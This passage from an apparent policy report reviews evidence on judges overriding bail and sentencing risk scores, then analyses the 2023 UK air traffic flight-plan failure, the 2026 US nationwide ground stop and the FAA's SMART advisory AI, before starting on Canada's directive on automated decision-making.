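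*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) studied that arrangement in a large mid-Atlantic city. The details here come from the 2023 working paper, which has the same headline results and covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool is a simple points system that recommended detention for about 16 percent of defendants. Judges overrode 54 percent of its recommendations to detain and 12 percent of its recommendations to release. Because the tool recommended release much more often, slightly more than half of all overrides were harsher than the tool's recommendation.

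A judge who jails more people than the tool advises may simply be stricter, which is a preference and not a mistake. To separate strictness from skill, the researchers compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had released the 80 percent with the lowest scores. The measure is

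Δ = *M*(judge) − *M*(score),

where *M* is the share of released defendants who miss court or get arrested again. A judge who departs from the tool only because of a different view of how many people to release gets a Δ of zero. A positive Δ means that the judge picked the wrong people.

*M*(judge) comes directly from court records. For *M*(score), the researchers needed the misconduct rate of everyone below a given score, including those in jail. They again relied on near-random assignment. For each cut-off, they took the defendants below it and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of those the judge released. Some judges released almost everyone below the cut-off, so the researchers had to extend a line through the points only slightly to reach a release rate of 100 percent, where no outcomes are missing.

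On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher under the judges than it would have been under the score. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the score, and 69 percent did worse than releasing people at random. The 69 percent estimate has a standard error of 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 42 to 97 percent. The researchers' checks show that the comparison with the score is more reliable.

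| Version of the test | Share of judges who did worse than the score |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% |
| Offences weighted by their cost to society | 91% |
| Judges compared with a machine-learning model instead of the points system | 95% |
| Line extended only as far as the most lenient judge, with bounds for the remaining defendants | At least 87% |
| Separate groups by race, age, education or seriousness of charge | At least 74% in each |
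| No use of the random assignment of judges | Anywhere from 0% to 98% |

The last row shows how severe the selective-labels problem is. Without the comparison between judges, the same records would fit almost any conclusion.

The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and 15.9 percent of those released got into trouble. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been only 14.7 percent if the court had released everyone. Total misconduct would still have been somewhat higher, because the lower rate applies to more people. Out of every 100 defendants, about 13 got into trouble under the judges, and about 15 would have done so if all 100 had been released, but 17 more people would have stayed out of jail. These figures imply that about 9 percent of the jailed defendants would have got into trouble if released, a lower rate than among the people the judges did release. That estimate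 is very rough, because a small error in the 14.7 percent changes it a lot.

### What the better judges did

About 10 percent of judges beat the score. This was not just luck, since a judge's performance in the first half of the period predicted performance in the second (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise). Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a stronger and a weaker group because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably.

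The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often, at similar scores and for defendants with similar criminal records. Years of experience, political affiliation and having a law degree did not predict which group a judge belonged to. A police background was the only significant predictor, and judges who had one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

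The difference seems to come from how judges used facts that the score leaves out. The weaker judges were harder on defendants with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though these facts were weak predictors of risk. They were more willing than the stronger judges to release people accused of violence against an adult, though that accusation did predict misconduct. They also overreacted to unrelated events. After the weaker judges heard a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. The stronger judges' rate did not change. Across all judges, the release rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points for white defendants.

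Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, the weaker ones put more weight on demographic facts, especially race, while the stronger ones put more on mental health, addiction and ability to pay. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, treats the evidence on how better judges choose their information as suggestive, because it comes from only 62 judges.

The stronger judges may also have got better results by changing what defendants did, not only by predicting it better. They set money bail less often, and they were 9 points more likely to impose drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision. Treatment or supervision may have kept some defendants out of trouble. The study treats bail as a choice between release and detention, so it cannot easily separate this effect from better prediction. The difference matters to a court because a better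 model could copy a judge's predictions but would not by itself arrange treatment.

### A trial in Wisconsin that favoured the judge

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, in which the official deciding on bail saw the score in half the cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. They counted two kinds of error: demanding cash bail from someone who would have committed no new crime without it, and releasing someone without bail who was then arrested again.

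Needless bail normally cannot be observed, but randomisation lets researchers compare how often it occurs in the two groups. Suppose that 75 of every 100 defendants in each group would stay out of trouble if released without bail. If judges with the score release 60 of those 75 without bail, and judges without the score release 55, then 15 and 20 people get bail needlessly, a difference of 5. The difference would still be 5 if 70 or 80 defendants would stay out of trouble, so the researchers do not need to know that number. They only need it to be the same in both groups, which random assignment ensures on average.

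Judges who did not see the risk score went against its recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing it lowered that share by 5.6 percentage points, to about a quarter, but did not make their decisions measurably more accurate. Even the best rule the researchers could find for when to show the score would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

The trial had no group in which the score decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how the score alone would have compared with the judge. The range was narrow enough to show that relying on the score alone would have led to needless bail more often than the judge's decisions did. The researchers also varied how bad they considered a needless bail order compared with a release that ends in a new arrest, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad. The evidence did not favour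 the score alone at any of these weights, and it favoured the judge once needless bail counted as about 1.8 times as bad. The output of Llama 3, an older language model given the same inputs as the score, was also too harsh.

These results conflict with those from the mid-Atlantic city less than they appear to. Angelova and colleagues compared judge and score at the same release rate, so they tested only how well each ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the Wisconsin recommendations as issued, including the cut-off at which the formula switched from release to bail. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), suggested that those recommendations were harsher than necessary. The score may have ranked Wisconsin's defendants quite well but still led to too much bail because the cut-off was too low.

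The Wisconsin findings are also provisional. They cover about 40 percent of the cases in the trial, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of their method. Before the final results were available, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* that from January 2020 officials would receive the score for every eligible defendant in custody. The Dane County Community Justice Council heard the final findings four years later, according to its *2024 Year in Review*.

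### How a recommendation changes a judge's incentives

Kentucky offers a rare chance to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. In June 2011, the state began recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Judges already had access to these risk levels, and the way they were calculated did not change. If judges cared only about the information, the recommendation should have made little difference.

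Albright found that lenient decisions for these defendants rose by about 50 percent compared with high-risk cases. Part of that rise came from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels and now had to consider them. Albright adjusted for this by estimating that judges had already used the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After that adjustment, the estimated effect of the recommendation itself was a rise of 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people with minor charges and no risk factors, whose low risk was obvious without a score.

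The likely reason is that a judge who releases someone against the tool's advice takes all the blame if that person commits a crime, whereas the tool's designers share it if the tool recommended release. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) had described this possibility in a theoretical model, in which a recommendation becomes a default that people are reluctant to overrule. The same incentive pushes judges towards detention when the tool recommends it. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow detention advice just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual habits.

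Judges also ignored Kentucky's lenient advice more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, which widened racial disparities, according to research summarised in *Ghosting the Machine* (2023). The same research found no overall rise in releases. That may be compatible with Albright's result, since some defendants would have paid bail and been released anyway.

### Sentencing in Virginia: overrides with a purpose

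Virginia uses risk scores later in the process, when judges sentence offenders. The state abolished parole in 1994 and expected its prisons to fill up. *Assessing Risk* explains that the state adopted risk assessment to make room by steering low-risk nonviolent offenders towards alternatives to prison. In 2016, 46 percent of offenders eligible for the assessment scored as low-risk, according to *Judging Risk*.

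Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. In simulations, strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment, so the judges' discretion cancelled out a benefit. But following them strictly would also have meant longer sentences for young people.

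Youth is one of the best predictors of reoffending, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. Virginia's judges often spared young offenders despite their high scores. The Washington Informer reported that Stevenson and Doleac see this as a deliberate choice rather than a mistaken prediction. Many people would call these overrides just, even though they look like errors when measured by reoffending alone.

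That does not justify every departure from the recommendations. *Ghosting the Machine* reports that Virginia's judges differed widely in their attitudes to the tool, how well they understood it and how often they followed it. So two similar offenders could get different sentences depending on the judge. If the state wants to be lenient towards young offenders, it could write that into the recommendations, so that everyone can see the policy and it applies in every courtroom.

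### Should judges lose the power to override?

The mid-Atlantic study suggests that courts should restrict overrides. If nine in ten judges do worse than the score, letting them override it leads to more misconduct. Angelova and colleagues estimate about 300 extra cases a year in that city. Laboratory studies suggest the same. *Man and machine* describes an experiment in which people predicted better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but still much worse than the algorithm alone.

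Abolishing overrides, however, would differ from the arrangement that performed so well in the study, because there each judge still decided how many defendants to release and the score was used to decide which ones. It would also impose the cut-off chosen by the tool's designers, which can be the weakest part of the system, as in Dane County. To act on the evidence, a court would have to set its release rate openly and then check the cut-off against it.

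Letting only the best judges override the algorithm would be difficult, because even with more than three years of data, the researchers could not reliably rate individual judges. They suggest teaching judges which facts are worth considering, telling them regularly which released defendants got into trouble, and adding to the algorithm the useful facts that the better judges notice. These measures don't require a court to rank its judges, but the study did not test whether they work.

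Critics of restricting overrides object that judges may pursue legitimate aims the score ignores. This objection is persuasive for sentencing, where the law allows several aims, but weaker for bail in the mid-Atlantic city, where the law requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. The less accurate judges did not appear to be protecting any other value the researchers could measure. They did no better when the study counted only violent offences, and judges who were more accurate than the score also tended to produce smaller racial gaps.

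Another objection is that arrests are a poor measure of crime. Police find more offences where they patrol more, so a person in a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be rearrested for the same behaviour. A study that evaluates decisions by rearrest then favours the score, which was trained to predict the same flawed measure. Excluding race from the inputs doesn't fix this, because a criminal record partly reflects past policing. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only missed court dates, which depend much less on the police. This is good evidence that the judges' poor results are not an artefact of arrest data. It does not show that the score treats defendants fairly, since the score still uses prior arrests to predict whether they will come to court.

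The deepest disagreement is about whether a person facing jail is owed a decision by another person. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) sets out the case for individual judgement, including the need for someone who can overrule a score when the data are wrong or the case is unusual. The child protection workers who caught faulty scores in Allegheny County show that this need is real. But the same paper cites research in which a simple decision tree using a few facts could reproduce British judges' bail decisions, so a decision made by a human is not necessarily tailored to the individual.

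In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. The defendant then appeared by video from the jail for less than five minutes, usually without being asked a question. The study therefore shows that overrides based on a file do badly, but it did not test how judges would do if they listened to the defendant first. Defendants also received so little individual attention that a stricter rule on overrides would have taken little away. A court could require judges to give a reason for each override, such as an error in the record or a fact the score does not use, and give the defendant a real chance to supply one. Whether it could lawfully restrict overrides further depends on the rules about human review, which a later section covers.

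Some critics reject risk scores altogether because they think nobody should lose their liberty before trial because of a prediction. Under the New York reform that took effect in January 2020, people arrested for nonviolent crimes could go free without bail regardless of their risk, according to Yale Scientific. Like a risk score, this rule narrows judges' discretion, but anyone can read it. Harris County, Texas, adopted a similar rule for misdemeanours, its less serious offences, in 2019. Most people arrested for them now have a right to prompt release without a hearing, while cases such as family violence or repeated drunk driving go to a judge. Six years on, the change was associated with better public safety, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Ending Cash Bail for Most Misdemeanors Is Associated with Improved Public Safety*. This does not prove that the rule caused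 the improvement, but it suggests that a court can limit discretion in routine cases, and save its judges' time for difficult ones, without a risk score.

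## Air traffic control in 2023 and 2026: how much manual fallback can carry

Air traffic control broke down on a national scale in the United Kingdom on August 28, 2023 and in the United States on November 13, 2026. AI caused neither failure. The British one began with fixed-rule software that could not process a flight plan, and the American one with a newly installed network router. Both show how manual fallback performs under real load, which the studies of courts and child protection agencies could not show. A court that lost its risk-scoring tool for a day would hardly slow down, because a judge can set bail without a score, but air traffic services depend far more heavily on their computers.

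In both countries the automated backup failed along with the main system, and the authorities protected aircraft by letting far fewer of them fly.

### How one flight plan stopped the British system

Airlines must file a flight plan giving the aircraft type, speed and route before flying through controlled airspace. NATS, the company that runs en-route air traffic control in the UK, normally receives these plans from Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe. A NATS system called FPRSA-R reads each plan, works out the part of the route that crosses UK airspace, and passes it to the software that feeds controllers' workstations.

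According to NATS's internal investigation, staff processed flight plans mainly by hand in the late 1990s. From 2004 software did most of the work, and staff filled in what it could not translate. FPRSA-R replaced the older software in September 2018 and handled more than 15 million plans over the next five years without delaying a flight.

On the morning of August 28, NATS received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) found that the plan fully met international rules. It described the route partly as a list of waypoints, which are places on the map with short codes. Eurocontrol's computers had converted the plan to a European format and added waypoints, as they always do. The NATS software then had to find where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace, and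 it would accept an exit point only if the airline's original plan also contained it.

1. It identified the entry point, APSOV.
2. It considered SITET as the exit point. Eurocontrol had added SITET, so the original plan did not contain it, and the software correctly rejected it.
3. It considered ETRAT and rejected it for the same reason.
4. It considered DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, so the software accepted it. But the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain.

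The software now had a route that left UK airspace before entering it. It treated this as corrupt data, raised a critical error, disconnected itself and went into maintenance mode. Its designers intended this response, to keep false information from reaching controllers. The backup took over at once, processed the same plan and shut down in the same way, about 20 seconds after the plan first arrived at 08:32.

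More than 3,000 waypoints worldwide share a code with another waypoint, so duplicates alone do not cause trouble. This flight had also operated many times before, but its exact track changes from day to day. The failure required a particular combination of conditions, which the panel divides into four and NATS into six.

The two investigations disagree about whether the fault should have been caught beforehand. NATS says the combination would have been extremely difficult to predict, and it made no new recommendation on testing. But its own design document had required the software to cope with duplicate waypoints. The manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the coding was more complex than expected and that its programmers missed this piece of logic. The panel thought both companies should have checked it, and recommended that NATS review its software quality assurance. The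 panel has the better argument, because testers only needed to test a written requirement, not foresee a flight from Los Angeles over North Dakota.

### Why the backup stopped too

The main and backup systems stood in separate rooms, each with its own power supply and data feed, which protects against a fire, a power cut or a broken machine. But both ran the same software on the same kind of hardware, so a software error in one was also in the other. The panel calls this a common-mode failure.

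A simplified calculation, with invented figures, shows how much a shared weakness matters. Suppose the main system fails on one day in 1,000, and so does the backup. If their faults are unrelated, both fail together on one day in a million. Now suppose that one fault in ten comes from something they share. If *p* is the chance that a system fails on a given day and *β* is the share of faults with a common cause, the chance of losing both is about

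*βp* + ((1 − *β*)*p*)².

With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, that comes to about one day in 10,000, a hundred times as often as without the shared weakness. Nearly all of the risk comes from the first term, which a third identical system would not reduce.

The obvious remedy is a backup that runs different software. NATS has such backups for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio communication with aircraft. Neither NATS nor Frequentis Comsoft knew of any air traffic service that has one for flight plans. NATS told the panel that the main obstacle is the cost of developing, integrating and certifying a second version. The panel recommended that NATS review its policy and explain, with evidence, which systems have different software in the backup.

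A cheaper precaution would have been to keep the backup from receiving data that had just stopped the main system. Frequentis Comsoft agreed, with hindsight, that the designers should have done this. Both companies said the backup was mainly meant for hardware faults.

The software also could not set the troublesome plan aside for a person. Normally it rejects a small number of plans and defers them to staff, who correct them by hand. This time the error occurred before the software had finished the checks that would have released the plan from the queue. NATS argues that skipping the plan would have been unsafe, since the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or hundreds. Frequentis Comsoft points out that later messages often amend earlier ones, so a lost message can corrupt the data that follow. These are serious reasons to be careful about skipping plans, but because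 the software could not defer this one, staff had to take over all the plans at once.

### What seven terminals could do

FPRSA-R processes 700 to 800 flight plans in a typical busy hour and about 900 at the peak. Without it, staff could manually enter about 60 an hour, or 7.5 percent of 800.

That capacity reflected the normal job of manual entry, which is to correct the occasional rejected plan. NATS had seven terminals and enough trained people for that job at its Swanwick control centre in southern England. If all seven terminals were in use, 60 plans an hour works out at about seven minutes per plan. The Prestwick centre in Scotland also had terminals, but its staff used them only for very minor edits and had not been trained to enter a full plan. Prestwick therefore lacked the trained staff it needed to serve as a spare site, and training staff takes longer than supplying terminals.

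NATS also had a store of flight data. The software sends each flight's details to the controllers' system four hours before they are needed, so when processing stopped at 08:32, controllers still had information about flights until after midday. But the stored data start to go out of date immediately, because aircraft change speed, height and route. Someone has to enter those changes, and NATS estimates that after about two hours there are too many for people to keep up with. The four-hour store was therefore usable for only about two hours, and a longer one would not help much, because nobody would have corrected the extra data.

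Disruption also adds to the work. When flights run late, airlines file new routes and departure times to avoid the worst delays, and the same few people have to type in each change. An estimate of fallback capacity based on a normal day's workload will therefore be too high.

The limits on traffic followed the loss of accurate data:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:32 | Automatic processing stops |
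| 10:43 | NATS makes its first formal contact with Eurocontrol about restrictions |
| 11:00 | Limit of 360 flights an hour takes effect |
| 12:20 | Limit falls to 60 |
| 13:00 | Limit falls to 30 |
| 14:32 | NATS fully restores automatic processing |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the restrictions |
| 18:03 | NATS lifts the last restrictions |

At its lowest, the limit was half the number of plans that staff could enter in an hour. Staff gave priority to aircraft already in the air, because controllers needed those aircraft's details to keep them apart, so most of the plans staff entered were not for new departures. NATS set the limit according to how well staff were keeping up.

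NATS also could not stop all incoming traffic. Eurocontrol enforces restrictions by giving flights later departure slots, but it can do this only for flights leaving airports in the European Union, Scandinavia and neighbouring regions. These slots cannot delay a flight from Los Angeles, for example, or an aircraft that has already taken off.

### Six hours to find a stuck message

Engineers took most of the day to find what turned out to be a simple repair. The faulty plan was still queued in the system that passes messages to FPRSA-R. That system removes a message from its queue only after FPRSA-R confirms that it has processed it, and FPRSA-R could not process this plan. Each time engineers reconnected the two systems, the same plan went through first and caused another shutdown. Engineers had created a separate "pause" queue to hold back new messages, but the faulty one was not in it.

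NATS has four levels of engineering support. The engineers who are always on site can each work on 50 to 60 systems, so they know how to restart FPRSA-R but not how it works in detail. The specialists at the second level know about five systems each. They are on site on working days, but August 28 was a public holiday, so the specialist on duty was at home. The specialist tried to fix the fault remotely and then took an hour and a half to reach the centre for a full restart. NATS arranged these rosters around its maintenance schedule, which is empty on public holidays, but air traffic was close to its busiest.

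Engineers followed the procedure for calling in more help one level at a time. They took more than three hours to seek help from a third-level expert, who did not recognise the fault message, and more than four to contact the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft. The company estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes, because its engineers understood how the two systems interacted. They told NATS to move the stuck plan into the pause queue.

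The panel found other causes of delay. The engineers lacked clear documents showing how the systems connected, and had trouble verifying the specialist's password. No single person was in charge of the incident.

Calling the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, earlier might have saved more time than anything else. No more than two hours passed between the call and full recovery. If NATS had called at 09:30 and everything else had taken as long, it would have been back in service by about 11:30, before the harshest limits. That is probably optimistic, because the manufacturer said the work NATS's engineers had already done helped it rule out several causes quickly. NATS concluded that earlier contact would most likely have sped up the recovery. It recommended setting a time or other trigger for calling a supplier, and keeping the contact details of every supplier that offers round-the-clock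 support in one document.

### Why safety held while service collapsed

NATS and the panel both found that the failure caused no safety incidents. Several things made that possible. The software stopped instead of passing on a route it could not interpret. Controllers had accurate data for the first couple of hours, and they could still talk to aircraft and see them on radar because the fault did not affect those systems. As the data became less reliable, NATS and Eurocontrol cut the number of aircraft to a level the remaining staff could handle.

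The manual fallback kept aircraft apart, but it could not keep the airlines' timetable going, and NATS never intended it to. The panel accepts that the arrangement was satisfactory for safety, and calls the absence of incidents a significant achievement by the staff.

About 75 percent of the day's planned flights still operated, even though the fallback could handle only 7.5 percent of the usual plans. Much of the difference was probably due to the stored data in the morning and the repaired software in the evening. Staff also exempted some flights from the limits, particularly those that needed priority. If the fault had lasted until the next day, far fewer flights would have operated.

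Passengers bore most of the consequences. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, often for several days. NATS lifted its last restriction the same evening, but the backlog of people waiting for replacement flights lasted the rest of the week. The panel put the airlines' costs at about £65 million and the total cost at £75 million to £100 million.

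### The price of more fallback

The panel pressed NATS on why it did not keep more staff who could enter flight plans by hand. NATS replied that doing 80 percent of the software's work manually would take about 200 extra staff, rostered around the clock for the seven busiest months, and would cost £10.75 million a year. It considered that cost disproportionate.

That is less obvious from the figures than NATS suggests. At £75 million to £100 million per failure, the extra staff would pay for themselves if they prevented one such loss every seven to nine years. FPRSA-R had been running for almost five years when it failed. This comparison overstates the case for the manual option, because 200 people typing at 80 percent of normal capacity would not have prevented all the losses. But it is close enough that cost alone cannot settle the question.

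NATS's stronger objection is that so many people entering data by hand would make more errors, and controllers rely on those data to keep aircraft apart. The staff would also spend years waiting for a failure, and their skills could decay in the way Bainbridge described. The panel agreed that NATS should not try to build a manual substitute for the software, for reasons of both safety and cost.

Short of that, the panel recommended that NATS review its contingency arrangements to keep as much airspace capacity as possible available without restrictions, for as long as possible. It also recommended matching the engineers on site to the level of air traffic. NATS had calculated that keeping second-level specialists at both centres at all times would need 102 more engineers and cost £11.5 million to £16.9 million a year. The panel suggested providing this cover during the busy summer period,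 when a failure does the most damage.

These engineers would be a better investment than the typists in one respect, because they could help with faults in many systems, whereas the typists could replace only one system. But NATS's specialists stay expert by working on projects, and engineers employed mainly to stand by would not get that practice.

NATS engineers immediately added a filter upstream to block a repeat of the fault, and a permanent software fix followed within 21 days. These changes protect against the same coincidence of waypoints, but the two systems could still share another error that nobody has found.

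### The American ground stop of November 2026

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation and runs air traffic control. Its facilities communicate over a network that the contractor L3Harris operates. L3Harris' *FAA Telecommunications Infrastructure (FTI)* describes a system that connects more than 4,400 facilities and supports 45,000 flights a day.

At about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, November 13, 2026, the network became unstable at 17 of the 22 regional centres that direct aircraft at high altitude. Controllers reported intermittent radar and communications signals, at times on both their primary and backup lines (MPR News, *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router*, 2026). The government ordered a nationwide ground stop, the longest since the attacks of September 11, 2001. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. (Hanson,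 *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026).

A ground stop keeps aircraft from taking off until whoever ordered it releases them. The FAA's *Section 13. Ground Stop(s)*, part of its guidance to traffic managers, describes it as one of the most restrictive methods and tells staff to explore alternatives. It usually covers far fewer flights than a whole country's, such as all departures to San Francisco. Controllers still have to guide aircraft already in flight to a landing.

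The British had kept a small number of flights departing because their staff could type in flight plans. Typing cannot replace a radar signal or a radio link, so the Americans had to stop adding aircraft almost entirely. The intermittent signals may have made this more urgent, because controllers can plan around a line they know has failed but cannot safely depend on one that might drop out. The FAA's public account of the incident, *Nationwide Ground Stop*, says the agency acted "out of an abundance of caution".

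The disruption lasted much longer than the stop. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports delays and cancellations over three days, and CNA's *L3Harris blames router 'incompatibility' in US ground stop* (2026) puts the total at more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers. Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, gives nearly 20,000 cancellations, while Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, gives nearly 10,000. The lower figure fits better with CNA's total, which includes delayed flights as well as cancelled ones. Disruption continues after a stop because aircraft and crews end the day in the wrong cities, and the held flights have to be fitted around the next day's schedule. A later section works through the same kind of backlog in offices.

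### What investigators have found so far

The trouble started in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris was replacing old copper telephone lines with fibre optic cable. A technician tried and failed to install a new router there on October 21. When he returned on November 13, a fault in the main fibre line that he didn't know about kept him from configuring the router properly. "He ultimately forced it through," the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told a House committee on December 1. Bedford said this set off a cascade on a backup copper line and flooded the network with signals, according to NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026).

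The companies describe the same flood but explain it differently. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router and says the recent change from copper to fibre made it worse. It has asked a router manufacturer to modify its software. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which supplied the device that L3Harris installed, told Burke's publication that the device worked exactly as configured and did not fail. It also said it does not make the router that needs the software change.

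The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed L3Harris more directly on December 2. ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026) reports that he told a Senate subcommittee that L3Harris had misconfigured the router, creating a data loop, and that the network was inadequately monitored. He conceded that the government had not overseen the contractor closely enough. His department then asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, including whether the company had misrepresented any of it. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over test logs.

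These accounts largely agree on the engineering. A router that could not connect properly kept trying, and older parts of the network could not cope with the messages. It is still unclear who should have prevented the failure. Everyone who has given an explanation has something to lose, so the inspector general's findings should be more reliable than any of the statements so far.

Some of the remaining risk lies in other installations. Another router that L3Harris had installed in Texas a few weeks earlier had also malfunctioned. The FAA stopped installing new routers after the failure, and L3Harris has added temporary protections until the software is changed.

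Politicians have mostly discussed the age of the equipment. Days before the stop, the administration asked Congress for $30 billion to modernise air traffic control, on top of $12.5 billion that Congress had already provided. Afterwards it raised the request to $50 billion. The copper line helped to spread the fault, so replacing old lines may well make the network more robust. But the stop happened during an upgrade, and so did the failed first attempt. A network is at its most fragile while old and new equipment run side by side, and the FAA will be running both for years. L3Harris had completed more than 70 percent of the move to fibre.

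### SMART, the AI system that had just arrived

Suspicion briefly fell on SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), an AI planning system. The FAA had extended it to the airspace of all 22 regional centres on November 10, three days before the ground stop. The $875 million system, built by the startup Air Space Intelligence, combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts where traffic will become congested and suggests other routes.

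SMART gives advice and does not control aircraft. According to ABC News' *Questions around FAA's new SMART AI system* (2026), a team of specialists in one office near Washington works with the system's output and sends recommendations to the FAA's national command centre, which relays them to controllers around the country. The controllers then consider whether to use them.

One use is finding routes through bad weather. The FAA has usually closed large rectangular blocks of airspace around storms, although storms are irregular and often have gaps that aircraft could safely fly through. SMART is meant to show those gaps. The FAA says that in an autumn trial around Washington, the system helped to reroute 180 flights and saved an average of ten minutes and 80 gallons of fuel on each. The agency's figures do not show how often controllers rejected the advice or whether they were right to.

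Officials have denied any link with the ground stop from the start. The homeland security secretary said the same day that there was no sign of one. Leaders of the transportation department and the FAA repeated this on Saturday, and Air Space Intelligence said neither SMART nor its connection to the FAA had caused the stop. These early denials called for some caution because investigators were still looking for the cause and the speakers had promoted or sold the system.

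The later findings are much better evidence, and nothing made public so far connects SMART to the ground stop. Bedford, Duffy and L3Harris all trace the failure to the router and the network. L3Harris does not mention SMART in its explanation, even though it would benefit from sharing the blame. The first failed installation in Arkansas also came almost three weeks before the national rollout.

House Democrats had already raised concerns about SMART on October 13, when they asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine the system. They wrote that frontline safety staff apparently had little or no say in its development and had received limited training. They also warned that the AI might interfere with experienced controllers' decisions or invent safety-critical information.

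Having several people review each recommendation reduces the second risk if each of them actually checks it. But a controller may reasonably assume that the specialists near Washington have already checked it, while the specialists may expect the controller to catch any local problems. Limited training makes this worse, because a controller who does not know what SMART takes into account cannot easily tell what it has missed.

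Going back to manual planning should be easy for now, because controllers directed traffic without SMART until this autumn and the FAA could switch it off. But if SMART allows more flights through the same airspace and airlines schedule them, manual planning would no longer be enough, even if everyone remembered how to do it. The processing of British flight plans changed in a similar way. It was mainly manual in the late 1990s, but in 2023 people could barely keep it going by hand.

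### What the two failures have in common

| | United Kingdom, 2023 | United States, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fault | Software confused two waypoints with the same code | New router flooded the network with messages |
| Why the backup failed too | It ran the same software on the same flight plan | Primary and backup lines depended on the same network |
| What people could still do | Enter about 60 flight plans an hour instead of 800 | Land aircraft, but allow almost no departures |
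| Length of the restrictions | About 7 hours | More than 4 hours |
| Disruption for passengers | The rest of the week | Three days |
| Number affected | More than 700,000 people | 1.5 million passengers |

Both countries had paid for a backup, but each backup had a weakness in common with the primary. In Britain, an engineer could easily have found it by comparing the two systems, which ran identical software. The American weakness was harder to spot from any one control centre, where a primary and a backup line may look separate. Only someone who traced both lines through the network would have found that a single router in Arkansas could disrupt them both.

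Public bodies can make the same mistake when people are the backup. Staff can back up software only if they have another way to learn the facts. If staff and software use the same database, a crash stops both. Wrong data are worse, because both will keep working and reach the same wrong decision, as in the early manual version of Robodebt.

Both air traffic services also depended on suppliers to understand their systems. Frequentis Comsoft, the manufacturer of the British system, said the British engineers could not have been expected to find the fault unaided, although it has an interest in saying so. Duffy told senators that people with the technical skills to supervise the American upgrade are hard to recruit. Even an agency with plenty of staff who can do the work by hand can be stuck in fallback for hours if nobody on site can repair the system.

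The way these services kept people safe is harder to copy. A controller who is short of information can hold an aircraft at the gate, where passengers lose time and money but are in no danger. Many government decisions lack such a safe default. Australia's employment department had one when it paused its automated cancellations, but an office that stops deciding new benefit claims leaves people waiting for money they may need.

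## What rules in Canada, the European Union and the United States require

Canada, the European Union and the United States all have rules for public bodies that automate decisions. The rules go into some detail about when a person must be able to overrule a system. They contain much less about who does the work when the system is down, which was the problem for air traffic services in 2023 and 2026.

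### Canada: a questionnaire decides how much people must do

Canadian federal departments must follow the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee, first issued in 2019. It was last amended on June 24, 2025 (Government of Canada, *Progress on AI in government*). Departments had a year to bring existing systems into line, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on complying with Canadian AI rules.

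The directive covers both fixed-rule software and machine learning, including systems that only assist an officer. Even a computer-generated summary of an applicant's file counts, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The immigration department's generative tools are therefore not exempt just because officers decide applications. The directive also covers pilots that affect real clients, but not software that only calculates a fee or checks an age limit set in law. It applies to about 97 federal institutions, but not to the Canada Revenue Agency or the provinces, so it does not govern Quebec's Project UNIR.

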